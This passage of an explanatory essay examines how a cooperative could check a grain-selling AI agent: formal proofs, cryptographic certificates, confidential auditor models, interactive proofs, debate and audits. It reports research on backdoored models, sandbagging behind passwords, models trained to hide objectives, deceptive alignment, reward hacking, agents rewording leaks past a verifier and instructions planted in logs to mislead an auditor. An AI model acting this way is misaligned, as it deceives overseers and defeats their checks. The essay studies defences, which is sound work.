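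None of these assumptions concerns the agent's intentions, so people can examine them once and rely on them for every agent that uses the same system. Ciliberto and colleagues propose packaging each tool with its model, its proofs and a list of the conditions it needs, so that a payment tool, for example, can serve many contracts. The parties would record who is responsible for each condition that remains unproved. The payment provider would be responsible for its spending limits, and the hotel for keeping the room.

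But no proof checker can settle these claims, because they are about hotels and payment companies. In the terms used for the grain barrier, the Airlock has an excellent kernel, and most of the doubt is about the context.

### Cryptographic certificates

Gabbay (2026), in *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, pursues the same aim with a different kind of proof, related to the ones that show what a model computed. The parties write their policy in formal logic, and a compiler turns it into arithmetic in which zero means true and any positive number means false. An equation becomes the square of the difference between its two sides. "And" becomes addition, because a sum of such numbers is zero only if all of them are. "Or" becomes multiplication, because a product is zero if any factor is. Take the rule that the price p must be $210 and the grade g must be 1 or 2. It becomes

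(p − 210)² + (g − 1)²(g − 2)² = 0.

Grade 2 grain at $210 gives 0, so the sale complies, but grade 3 at the same price gives 4 and doesn't comply. The agent attaches to its action a short cryptographic proof that it has data satisfying the equation, and the recipient rejects the action if the proof fails.

The main attraction is that some of the data can stay hidden. Suppose the cooperative has a price floor of $200 and has published it as a sealed value. The agent could then prove to a buyer that a price of $210 is at or above the floor, and so authorised, without revealing the floor.

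A certificate covers only the compiled policy and the data the agent supplies. In the travel contract, the agent has to prove a call safe for every outcome the tool's model allows. Gabbay provides no counterpart to these tool models, so whoever writes the policy must work out what an approved action might cause. Gabbay also warns that a certificate doesn't prove that the policy was wise or that the compiler has no bugs.

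"Proof" has a looser meaning in some systems. *Proof of Execution* (Rhodes and Kang, 2026) describes one in which a gateway signs its permission for each action and a recorder keeps a history that nobody can alter unnoticed. An early prototype added only about 2.7 milliseconds to a minimal task. Such a history would help the cooperative with a conduct check, but it would show only that the gateway allowed a sale. Whether the sale complied with the agreement would depend on the gateway's rules.

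### Enforcing the floor price

For the grain agent, the clause could be that the cooperative receives at least $200 for every tonne sold. The agent can prove that a sale at $205 a tonne satisfies this clause, but can't prove it for a sale at $195. The proofs add little in this example, since a short program can compare a price with $200 without the agent's help.

Custody of the payments would also protect the cooperative from secret rebates. Under the simple barrier, a contract at $205 could conceal a $10 rebate. If buyers have to pay into an account that the Airlock controls, and the clauses limit what anyone may deduct before the cooperative gets its money, the firm has to fund any secret rebate itself and the cooperative still receives $205. Someone would still have to weigh the truck, and the firm could still favour a buyer by selling at $205 when others would pay $230, though that wouldn't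 break the floor promise.

Proofs become useful when a promise is hard to check without one. Suppose the cooperative has twelve trucks, and the agent promises never to accept an order that would make a delivery late. Finding out whether a new order fits with forty existing ones could take a long search. But if the agent has found a schedule that works, it can submit that schedule as its proof, and the Airlock only has to confirm that no truck is in two places at once and every delivery is on time.

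A fixed rule, such as a limit of three orders a week, would be easier to enforce but would reject orders the trucks could have handled. Ciliberto and colleagues make the same point about the travel budget. A cap of 600 euros a night would keep the trip under 2,000 euros, but it would forbid one night at 900 and two at 500, which come to 1,900. They prove that no safe rule using the same information and tool models can allow a call that fails the obligation. This result is slightly less impressive for the travel budget than it sounds, because a rule that kept a running total would also allow the 900-euro night.

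### Keeping the floor secret

The travel contract protects the passport well because the agent never has to read it. The Airlock hides the file's contents from the agent and sends the file to the consulate when the agent asks. But the grain agent has to see the price floor to decide which bids to refuse.

If the cooperative hides the floor anyway, the agent has to prove each sale safe for every floor consistent with what it can see. If the agent knows only that the floor is at most $210, it can prove a sale safe only at $210 or more. The Airlock would then block a sale at $205 that the cooperative would have accepted. In effect, the cooperative has raised its floor to $210 and has to keep that figure secret instead.

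If the agent does know the floor, the contract has to restrict what the agent tells buyers, and banning the figure 200 would not stop the leak through three offers. Nobody can recognise this kind of leak from a single message. An offer of $228 reveals something about the floor if the agent calculated it from the floor, but is harmless if the agent would have made the same offer whatever the floor was. To prove the offer harmless, the agent would therefore have to prove what it would have done with a different floor. That means proving something about how the agent works, which checking each action was meant to make unnecessary.

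The cooperative could avoid this by giving up conversation. A tool could send buyers only prices, at fixed times, from a list ($240, $235, $230 and so on) drawn up without reference to the floor. The Airlock could enforce this exactly, and a buyer would learn about the floor only from where the agent stopped. But an agent restricted in this way hardly bargains, and the cooperative might do as well with an auction.

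Even this protects the floor only if the agent has no other channel to buyers. Ciliberto and colleagues point out that an agent that sends its observations to an outside company's model reveals them to that company, even if the Airlock checks every tool call. If the grain firm ran its agent in the Airlock but the underlying model on its own servers, its employees could read the floor there. The cooperative would therefore have to insist that the model also run on attested hardware, or with a company that has no interest in the grain trade.

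The parties have to close the uncontrolled channel, or limit it so that nothing the agent could send through it would break a clause. Listing the channel in the tools' models doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the travel agent could also send email directly, with a copy of the passport attached. If the models included this channel, every call would have a possible outcome in which the agent emailed the passport to a stranger while the call was running. The agent could never prove that the clauses would hold, and the Airlock would refuse even harmless bookings. If the models left the channel out, the bookings would go ahead, but the theorems would no longer apply.

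### Promises that need judgement

Nobody can write a formula for whether a hotel suits a family. For such questions, the parties appoint an expert when they sign the contract and agree to treat the expert's verdict as the truth. The expert may be a person or a particular AI model with a particular prompt. In the travel contract, an expert model rates hotels from photos and reviews. The agent then only has to prove that the recorded rating is at least 7, which is trivial.

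The cooperative could also use an expert model for secrecy. The model would read each outgoing message along with the conversation so far, and the clause would allow only messages that the model had judged discreet. The Airlock could guarantee that every message sent had been reviewed, but the quality of the review would depend entirely on the expert model, whose reliability is a separate problem. The model would also have to know the floor.

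An agent can also make repeated attempts to leak information. Recording each verdict stops it from resubmitting the same message, but not from rewording it. If the expert wrongly passes 2% of leaking messages, and its mistakes are independent, an agent that tries 50 wordings has about a 64% chance of getting one through. With a limit of three attempts, the chance falls to about 6%. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend limiting repeated attempts and, before signing, testing proposed experts on borderline and adversarial cases.

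### How much exists

Ciliberto and colleagues have formalised their definitions and theorems in Lean and published the code. They haven't yet tested the system in use, and the exchanges about the Aurora and the Belvedere are illustrations that use simplified proofs. The theory so far covers one agent under one contract, and they plan a second paper on several agents that share resources.

Necula's worry about finding proofs is less serious than it was in 1997, because language models can now write formal proofs in large numbers. Many obligations would also be routine arithmetic, like the one for the Aurora. Writing the contract may be harder. A contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring their dates to match, and the agent could then book a useless trip and prove that every step met the contract. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that other AI agents could draft the clauses,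 explain them in ordinary language, and look for absurd outcomes that the clauses allow, so that the parties can fix them before signing.

They also set out what a test should measure: whether contracts capture what people meant, whether agents find proofs before their view of the situation is out of date, and how the total overhead compares with that of other safeguards. They want results to include tasks completed as well as violations prevented, since an Airlock could prevent every violation by rejecting every call. Gabbay's certificates are at an earlier stage. The translation from logic to arithmetic has a proof of correctness, but work on a practical cryptographic version is still under way, and the remaining tasks include measuring the resources needed to produce a certificate.

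## The case for verifier models

Even with the Airlock, the secrecy promise depended on an expert model's judgement of each message. Supporters of verifier models, AI models that check other AI systems, would give such a model a much larger role. A human auditor has time for only some of the agent's conversations and can't unlearn the price floors of 300 clients afterwards. A language model can read all 10,000 messages from a season, and its operator can wipe its memory when it finishes. Using AI to check AI might also let people's checks keep up as agents become more capable.

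The obvious objection is that the cooperative would then have to trust the verifier model. Supporters reply that the cooperative can limit what the verifier can reveal, and can structure the questioning so that even a weak verifier detects lies told by a more capable agent.

### A model as a confidential inspector

Suppose the cooperative wants to know whether the firm's agent ever told a buyer its floor. The firm won't show its logs, because they also contain other clients' floors. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, puts an auditor model between the two sides. The model runs in attested hardware, reads the firm's files, and answers the cooperative's questions with only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An audit has five steps:

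1. The firm hashes every file it offers for inspection, signs the list of hashes and sends it to the auditor. If the firm changes a file after that, the auditor will notice.
2. The firm sets limits, for example 40 questions in a session and 50 requests for data per question.
3. Both sides confirm by remote attestation that the auditor is running the published program.
4. The cooperative's own AI agent breaks a broad question into narrow ones. For each one, the auditor lists, searches and reads files until it reaches an answer. A filter blocks any reply except the four allowed.
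5. The auditor and the firm keep a running hash of everything they exchange, and both sign it. The cooperative receives a signed certificate for each answer. Only the firm can decrypt the auditor's full reasoning, which it can produce in court if it needs to.

A choice among four answers carries at most two bits of information, so 40 questions can reveal at most 80 bits. Rowstron points out that this is too little to reconstruct a 256-bit key or a model's weights. But it is enough to reveal a price floor. If the floor is a whole number of dollars between $180 and $220, six yes-or-no questions can find it among the 41 possibilities by halving the range each time. A cooperative could learn six rivals' floors in one session. The firm would therefore need to approve each question in advance, which Rowstron suggests as a simple extension, and limit the number of sessions.

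Rowstron tested the system on the published code of 21 computer science projects, treating the code as private. The system answered five questions about each project, starting with whether the code implemented what the accompanying paper described. Each audit took between 20 and 85 minutes. With the right paper, the system answered yes to the first question for 18 projects, "partial" for two and no for one. With a wrong paper picked at random, it answered no all 21 times. It also reported that Rowstron's own project lacked the limits on the number of questions described in an early draft of the paper, which Rowstron had not yet programmed. The cooperative wants a similar check, comparing what a firm says about its system with the system itself.

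The answers were much less stable on three questions that were not about the paper: whether the code was complete and tested, whether it was of production quality, and whether its cryptography was correct. Although the code was the same in both runs, 18 of the 63 answers changed, including five on cryptography that switched between yes and no. Rowstron considers these borderline cases, which is plausible for "production quality" but less so for cryptography. The system also judged one project complete, although a coding tool with full access reported that its source files were empty skeletons.

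A real audit would be harder. Rowstron emulated the trusted hardware and used a Gemini model on Google's servers, because the small models that can run entirely inside the hardware are less capable. The projects' authors also had no reason to deceive the auditor. A grain firm might plant an instruction in its logs to ignore errors, and Rowstron concedes that the auditor can't avoid reading it. But the firm would have signed the hash of the file containing that instruction, creating evidence against itself. The cooperative can ask the auditor whether the files contain such instructions, but it would probably need a court order to see the evidence.

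### How much the inspector may say

Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference*, had already proposed using a model as a trusted third party, the neutral intermediary that cryptographers usually try to do without. Cryptography can show which of two millionaires is richer without revealing either fortune, but only because "richer" has an exact mathematical meaning. Nobody can write an equally exact formula for whether a business stores customer data carelessly. In one of the paper's examples, a regulator and a business agree on a model, a fixed prompt and a YES or NO output, and the model then reads the business's code. The model must keep nothing between sessions, and fixed rules must control its inputs and outputs.

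Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, built a version that can answer in ordinary sentences. Three clinics could use it to learn which classes of drug they all prescribe without showing one another their lists. A model running in trusted hardware could still reveal secrets in its answers, so Duddu and He trained theirs not to repeat sensitive text and added a monitor that paraphrases any answer that still reveals some.

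| Design | Who chooses the questions | What comes out | What limits leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues' regulator | Both sides, in advance | YES or NO | One bit per run |
| Rowstron's auditor | The party requesting the audit, as it goes along | One of four answers | Two bits per answer, and a cap on questions |
| Duddu and He's environment | The parties, in ordinary language | Free text | Training, and a monitor that rewrites answers |

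A single fixed question leaks the least information, but it doesn't let the cooperative follow up on a suspicious answer. Free text would give the cooperative the most information. Duddu and He report negligible leakage in their trials, but a new kind of question might leak more. The limit of two bits per answer holds whatever the model does.

A one-word answer also makes false alarms hard to resolve, because the cooperative can't see the reason for it. A wrongly accused firm will often have evidence that clears it, such as an email in which the client authorised the disclosure. The two sides could agree beforehand that the firm may submit such evidence to the inspector and ask for a second ruling. The inspector should also record failed appeals, because otherwise a dishonest firm could keep rewording its excuse until it worked.

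### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

An inspector small enough to run inside trusted hardware may be less capable than the agent it inspects, but it might still catch the agent lying. In 1985 the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust.

Suppose a farmer can't tell two bins of wheat apart, and a grader says they hold different varieties. The farmer secretly tosses a coin to choose a bin, fills a cup from it, and asks the grader which bin the wheat came from. If the varieties differ and the grader can reliably tell them apart, the grader will be right every time. If both bins hold the same wheat, the grader can only guess.

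A well-known protocol applies this idea to graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. For example, a ring of six points and a pair of separate triangles each have six points and six lines, with two lines meeting at every point. But they are not isomorphic, because the ring is in one piece. In large graphs the difference can be much harder to find. Suppose a prover claims that two graphs, G₀ and G₁, are not isomorphic. Each round goes as follows:

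1. The verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose G₀ or G₁.
2. It shuffles the labels of the chosen graph at random and sends the result to the prover.
3. The prover names the graph it thinks the verifier chose.
4. The verifier rejects the claim if the prover is wrong.

If the claim is true, a powerful enough prover can compare the shuffled graph with both originals and always answer correctly. If the claim is false, a shuffled copy of G₀ is exactly as likely to look any given way as a shuffled copy of G₁. The prover then has a probability of 1/2 of being right, however much computing power it has. The verifier tosses a new coin each round, so a cheating prover survives 20 rounds with probability

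(1/2)²⁰ = 1/1,048,576,

which is less than one in a million. The verifier has only tossed coins and shuffled labels, and it never needed to know how to compare two graphs.

An interactive proof must have two properties. Completeness means that if the claim is true and the prover follows the protocol, the verifier accepts with high probability. Soundness means that if the claim is false, the verifier rejects with high probability whatever the prover does. In the graph protocol, the verifier always accepts a true claim from an honest prover, and accepts a false one less than one time in a million. Soundness must hold even against provers far more capable than the verifier, so the cooperative wouldn't need to know how capable the firm's model was.

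The method also works beyond graphs. A verifier with modest computing power can check any claim that a computer with modest memory could settle, even if settling it would take an extremely long time.

### When the verifier makes mistakes

These results assume that the verifier carries out every check perfectly, which people don't. In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) analysed what happens when a fallible person questions a language model. Their example is a conference schedule that a model claims has no clashes, but the method also suits a sales ledger. Suppose the firm says it paid no secret rebates. The cooperative wants at most a 5% chance of accepting this claim from a firm that paid them on 5% or more of its sales. It picks sales at random and traces the payments. If the cooperative never makes a mistake, such a firm passes each check with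 probability at most 0.95, and 59 clean checks are enough.

Now suppose the person checking gets each check right with probability c. The guilty firm's chance of passing one check is then at most

1 − 0.05c.

With c at 0.99, the cooperative needs 60 checks, only one more than before, but the effect on the honest firm is much larger. Under Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's protocol, a single failed check is enough to reject the claim, and the chance of carrying out all 60 correctly is 0.99⁶⁰, or about 55%. A person who makes one mistake in a hundred checks could therefore reject an honest firm about 45% of the time. Rechecking each apparent failure would prevent most of these mistakes. Still, routine checking requires more consistency than most people have, and software could supply it.

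Zhang, Foster and Sedoc would accept an AI model as the checker only if someone could bound its chance of passing a false claim for every strategy the prover might use, not just on average. Language models used as judges tend to favour longer answers and their own answers, and a prover could exploit these biases.

### Training provers and verifiers

One way to improve a verifier is to train it against a prover trained to fool it. Cem Anil and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021 as prover-verifier games. Two neural networks train together, the verifier to reach the right verdict and the prover to make the verifier accept. If training goes well, the verifier learns which evidence a prover can't produce for a false claim, and nobody has to design the protocol by hand.

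In the original game, the prover sends a single message and the verifier then decides. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) proved that a solution to that game need not be a valid proof system. In their own version, the two networks exchange messages over several rounds, and the objective is to do well in the worst case. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that its solutions, in which the verifier commits to its strategy before the prover chooses one, correspond to valid proof systems. Their result doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will find such a solution.

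The first experiment used graphs of about ten points. By questioning the prover, verifiers learned to tell almost perfectly whether two graphs were isomorphic, and those too weak to solve the problem alone gained the most. The second experiment was closer to practical auditing. GPT-4o was the prover, and the weaker GPT-4o-mini had to decide whether a Python program did what its description said. The researchers had planted a subtle bug in half of the programs, typically by changing about seven characters. The best protocols improved accuracy by around 11% over a verifier trained alone. In one of these, the verifier cross-examined two provers that couldn't communicate with each other. Under that protocol, there were the fewest programs that the verifier got wrong every time.

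The advantage in average accuracy depended partly on the training method. When Hammond and Adam-Day replaced some of the verifier's guesses with the correct answers during training, the lone verifier became much more accurate too. The change also improved every protocol's worst-case results, which matter more if the prover is looking for a weakness. Kirchner and colleagues found in 2024 that this kind of training also made a model's solutions easier for people with limited time to check. But a trained verifier doesn't have the graph protocol's one-in-a-million guarantee, and Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating their methods as a guarantee of safety. The training also has the drawback of rewarding the prover for misleading others.

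### Debate

A prover that is lying won't point out the flaw in its own argument. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person or a weaker model judges between them. Each model can win by pointing out flaws in the other's argument.

Suppose the firm's model argues that none of the season's 10,000 messages revealed the floor. Its opponent replies that the agent offered one buyer $240, then $228, then $219.60. The opponent had to read many messages to find this leak, but the judge can confirm it without reading the other 9,997. It puts the three prices into the formula given earlier, which takes one line of arithmetic, and gets exactly $200.

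This works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists the other assumptions: the two models are equally able, they have the right incentives to argue, and one of them is truthful. If the cooperative's model is weaker than the firm's, it may overlook the three offers, and the judge will take its silence as a sign that nothing is wrong. A dishonest debater can also construct a long argument whose flaw is very hard to find. Finally, the two models might collude.

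Experiments with human judges are encouraging, though the gains are modest. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports experiments in which 507 people in total judged claims about unfamiliar science and technology, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read an exchange involving Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but a single adviser arguing for one answer didn't improve it (51.3% before, 48.8% after). With two possible answers, 57.6% is not far above guessing, and a cooperative would be unwise to rely on it when a harvest is at risk. Weighted voting among several judges raised accuracy to 65.3%, and a cooperative has many members who could vote.

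AI judges had mixed results. In the simplest version of the test, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though that fall could be chance. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer a plausible explanation for such results. They paired stronger models with weaker judges on programming and logic problems, and gave each judge a critic's view of the proposed answer. This helped in three of five pairings, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did less checking when it had a critic.

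Where the critic helped, a judge could supervise a much stronger model. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles, against 62.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A critic still improved Flash's verdicts on Pro's answers by 14 points, on a scale that gives equal weight to accepting right answers and rejecting wrong ones. Further rounds of rebuttal produced no measurable improvement. This suggests that the cooperative could cheaply have one model search the logs for leaks and another check each leak it reports.

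Debate may be more valuable during training, when a model has many chances to learn its judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to win approval for wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it, and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers.

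The critic also had to be restrained, because in early trials it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, since the judge was biased towards length. Limiting criticisms to 150 words or less stopped this, but it also prevented the critic from fully explaining complicated errors. An opponent in a debate over the grain logs would need a similar limit, and the three offers fit easily within it.

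### One prover and a sample of human judgements

Chen and colleagues looked for protocols that need no honest opponent. But classical interactive proofs apply to fully specified calculations, and deciding whether a message is discreet takes human judgement. Computer scientists treat such a judgement as a call to an oracle, a black box that returns only an answer. Debate can work with oracles in general, but earlier researchers proved that no efficient single-prover protocol can. If a conclusion depends on all of the oracle's answers, the verifier has to check each one.

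A single prover is enough if the conclusion is robust, meaning that it doesn't change when a small fraction ε of the answers is wrong. Suppose the firm's model labels each of the 10,000 messages as discreet or leaking and reports that 1% of them leaked. It commits to the labels with a hash and proves cryptographically that they support its report. The cooperative then picks 2/ε of the labels at random and asks a person to judge those messages. If ε is 2%, the person reads 100 messages instead of 10,000. If more than 2% of the labels are false, the chance that the sample contains none of them is at most about

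(1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%.

With 300 messages it falls to about 0.2%. If the person agrees with every label in the sample, the cooperative can be fairly confident that at most 3% of all messages leaked, made up of the 1% that the firm admitted and up to 2% that it mislabelled.

The firm promised that its agent would never reveal the floor. That promise isn't robust, because one false label among 10,000 can hide the leak that breaks it. Even a 3% rate allows 300 leaks, which could spoil nearly a third of the firm's 1,000 sales. The protocol is much better suited to a promise that tolerates a few failures, such as answering most buyers within an hour.

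Chen and colleagues also have a protocol for oracles that behave like a polynomial of low degree, a formula built from limited powers. Two different formulas of this kind agree at very few points, so comparing them at one random point almost always exposes a false answer, much like the random check on a multiplication described earlier. The verifier needs only one query. Any fixed database can take this form, so the protocol might suit a claim about payment records, if the bank were willing to compute the value at the random point. No one knows of such a formula for human judgement. Chen and colleagues have not yet tried either protocol in practice, and they don't know which real tasks are robust enough.

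### Turning a promise into something provable

In each of these proofs, the claim is already true or false when the questioning starts. The two graphs stay the same for all 20 rounds. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc explicitly require that the claim have a definite truth value and that the records it refers to not change during the review. "The agent will never reveal the floor" meets neither condition, because the parties haven't agreed what counts as revealing the floor and next month's conversations don't exist yet.

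Supporters of verifier models can reply that the cooperative should break the promise into claims that do have fixed truth values. Before the season, the firm commits to its agent's weights and prompt and claims that the agent leaks in fewer than 1% of simulated sales of an agreed kind. During the season, a verifier model checks each message before the agent sends it. Afterwards, the log is complete and an inspector can query it. Attested hardware shows that the agent tested in the simulations also wrote the messages in the log. None of these claims is the original promise, but passing all these checks would give the cooperative a fairly good reason to believe the promise.

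If an expert model settles vague words, as in the travel contract, a claim also becomes definitely true or false, though perhaps not in the sense the cooperative cares about. Shumailov and colleagues accept that nobody can fully prove completeness or soundness for questions in ordinary language, because there is no exact function to compare the answers with. The cooperative may still prefer a fallible answer about discretion to a perfect proof of something else.

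A firm might make the more ambitious claim that no message of up to 1,000 tokens could make its agent reveal the floor. Once the parties have defined "reveal" precisely, this claim about fixed weights is either true or false. In principle it has an interactive proof, because a computer could settle it by trying every message while reusing the same memory. But the honest prover would have to do that search, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ messages. Soundness would protect the cooperative from a lying firm, but an honest firm couldn't produce the proof, because it doesn't know whether the claim is true. It can offer only results from a sample of conversations, in which the agent might recognise that it is being tested.

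## Whether an inspection can find a concealed intention

An auditor can check facts about the firm by comparing contracts with bank statements, but one who tests the agent, questions it or examines its weights is looking for a disposition, and can find one only if it leaves a recognisable sign. For example, the grain agent might keep the cooperative's floor secret from every buyer but one. The firm may have trained it to do this, or it may have picked up the habit from training on past deals in which that buyer was favoured. "Intention" here means such a disposition, whether or not the agent has anything like a mind. Researchers disagree about how often an inspection would find one, and their arguments draw on a theorem and a series of experiments.

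### Undetectable backdoors

The theorem concerns a company that trains a model for a client and hides a backdoor in it, meaning behaviour that appears only on a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company for a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The model works as ordered for everyone without a secret key, which the company keeps. Anyone with the key can get any application approved by altering a few trivial details.

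To define "undetectable", let A be any inspection procedure that runs in polynomial time, which means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. Its advantage is

| P(A flags a backdoored model) − P(A flags an honestly trained model) |.

Guessing gives an advantage of 0, and perfect detection gives 1. A backdoor is undetectable if every such procedure has a negligible advantage. Black-box undetectability covers procedures that can only submit inputs and see the outputs. White-box undetectability also covers procedures that have the training data and the complete model, including every weight.

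Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any classifier if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes they exist. A tester without the backdoor's key can't find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ.

The white-box result is stronger but much narrower. It covers two kinds of neural network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights. For one, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, as does much of the encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, it assumes that no efficient algorithm can detect a planted clique, a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph. The result doesn't apply to modern language models,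 because they have many layers and training adjusts all of them.

Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) brought the theory closer to practice in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*. They built a working version of the lattice-based backdoor with ordinary scientific software, and their statistical tests detected no difference between altered and clean models.

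*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box guarantee to image classifiers of the kind people download. Nobody has an exact description of honestly trained weights, so the paper uses a clean model with random noise added to its weights as the standard of comparison. It proves that no efficient inspection can distinguish the backdoored model from this noisy one. An auditor might reasonably ask why a supplier had added noise. Still, three existing detection tools had an average advantage of only 0.12.

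*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) studies deep networks with a fixed, random first layer that compresses the input, and later layers that meet a smoothness condition. If the first layer turns n numbers into m, even an inspector with unlimited computing power has an advantage over guessing of at most about √(m/n) in detecting a backdoor. For a layer that turns a million numbers into a hundred, this limit is about 0.01, ignoring logarithmic factors. The paper also reports a weakness that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out in the lattice-based backdoor of 2022. An outsider without the key can fool the model more effectively than the key's owner can.

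A 2024 result by Kalavasis and colleagues already applied to language models, at least in theory. Bogdanov and colleagues explain that it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is still far too inefficient to use. The result also requires even honest models to contain scrambled programs, and an auditor could refuse to approve any model that did.

### What follows for an auditor

If the company that trained a model had the motive and skill to plant a backdoor, an auditor who reports no backdoor can mean only that the audit didn't find one. The black-box argument also applies to the grain agent. If the agent reveals the floor only in reply to a message that nobody could compose without a secret key, no feasible number of test conversations will trigger this behaviour.

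Inspection may still be useful against the frauds a grain firm is likely to commit. The theorem describes what a skilled adversary could do, but a firm that can telephone its favourite buyer has little reason to hide a trigger using lattice cryptography. The cryptography also hides only the trigger. Once a buyer uses it, the agent sends a message that reveals the floor, and a conduct check can find that message in the log.

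A system could also develop a concealed disposition that nobody planted. *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* (Hilton, 2024) describes the worry that a system might notice whether it is in training and behave well only while it is. This would resemble a backdoor triggered by the end of training, except that ordinary training involves no secret key to hide the trigger. The system has to recognise its opportunity from what it can observe, so an auditor who imitated that opportunity well enough would see the bad behaviour. This might be hard if the system looks for something like a real payment arriving in a real account, but no theorem shows that it is impossible.

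Hilton's colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) looked for general limits on defending against backdoors in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024). They assume the attacker must make the backdoor work for a randomly chosen trigger. If computing power is unlimited, defence is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic computing power, defence is easier than learning, but it becomes impossible for functions complicated enough to hide scrambled programs. Large neural networks may well be that complicated. Whether training would ever produce such a hiding place by accident is a separate question, and ARC acknowledges in *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* that what these results show about that question is limited by the strength of the analogy.

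### Auditing games

If somebody knows the right answer, experiments can measure how often auditors find it. In an auditing game, one group trains a hidden behaviour into a model, and another group tries to find out what it is.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues ran an early game in which teams tried to find a model's hidden objective. They trained the model to pursue high scores by exploiting flaws in the scoring, and then trained it to conceal this objective. The teams had different levels of access to the model. Three of the four found the objective, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) adds that direct questioning never worked under realistic conditions, whereas tools that read the model's internal activity could recover the objective.

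Auditors did much worse in a game at the UK AI Security Institute, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means performing below one's real ability in a test. A red team prepared five models, three of them honest and two that imitated a weaker model unless the input contained a password. It gave some models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives or switching languages, to mislead the auditors. The auditors, a blue team of three or four people, had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers without training the models.

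The blue team classified one model of the five correctly. It put the chance of sandbagging above 90% for all three honest models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", but Cedar was a sandbagger. If anything, the models it flagged were more likely to be honest, though five models are too few to establish that. The team relied mostly on reading transcripts and varying the prompts. Probes, simple detectors that look for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, responded to one of the sandbaggers but also to the double negatives, and the team didn't trust them.

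The blue team then had another 80 hours and could now also train the models. Training on one correct worked answer was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance, which exposed Cedar. But honest models sometimes improved with training too, and the team finished with two right out of five. It ran out of time to try the method on the task the other sandbagger was failing, though later analysis suggests it would have worked there.

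These were hard cases because the red team had trained the deception in directly and chosen tests that suited the deception. The false alarms matter as much to the cooperative as the missed sandbagger, because an honest firm whose agent has peculiar habits could lose its certificate.

### AuditBench

A human team can play such a game only once, because afterwards it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a language model as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained half on example conversations and half on documents describing the behaviour, then trained every model not to admit to it, using either a milder or a stricter method.

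The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with a model and use one extra tool. It ended each investigation with ten guesses and succeeded if any was right. It ran 16 investigations for each combination of model and tool.

| What the investigator could use besides ordinary chat | Success over all 56 models |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
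| The model's own version of the user's messages, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Opening words forced into the model's replies, with a helper | 51.6% |
| These three methods without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing program | 30.9% |
| Adjustment of the model's internal activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The kind of model mattered at least as much as the tool. Averaged over the tools, the investigator succeeded 51.3% of the time with models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against admissions. It succeeded 22.2% of the time with models that had learned from conversations and had the more stringent training, and with those models no tool improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which kind future commercial agents will resemble.

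One of the 14 behaviours resembles the cooperative's problem. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treated everyone else normally, much as a grain agent might favour one buyer. Plain chat rarely revealed this. But when the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. By following this hint, the investigator identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, both with the milder training. An auditor could similarly have the grain agent write messages from buyers and see whose names come up.

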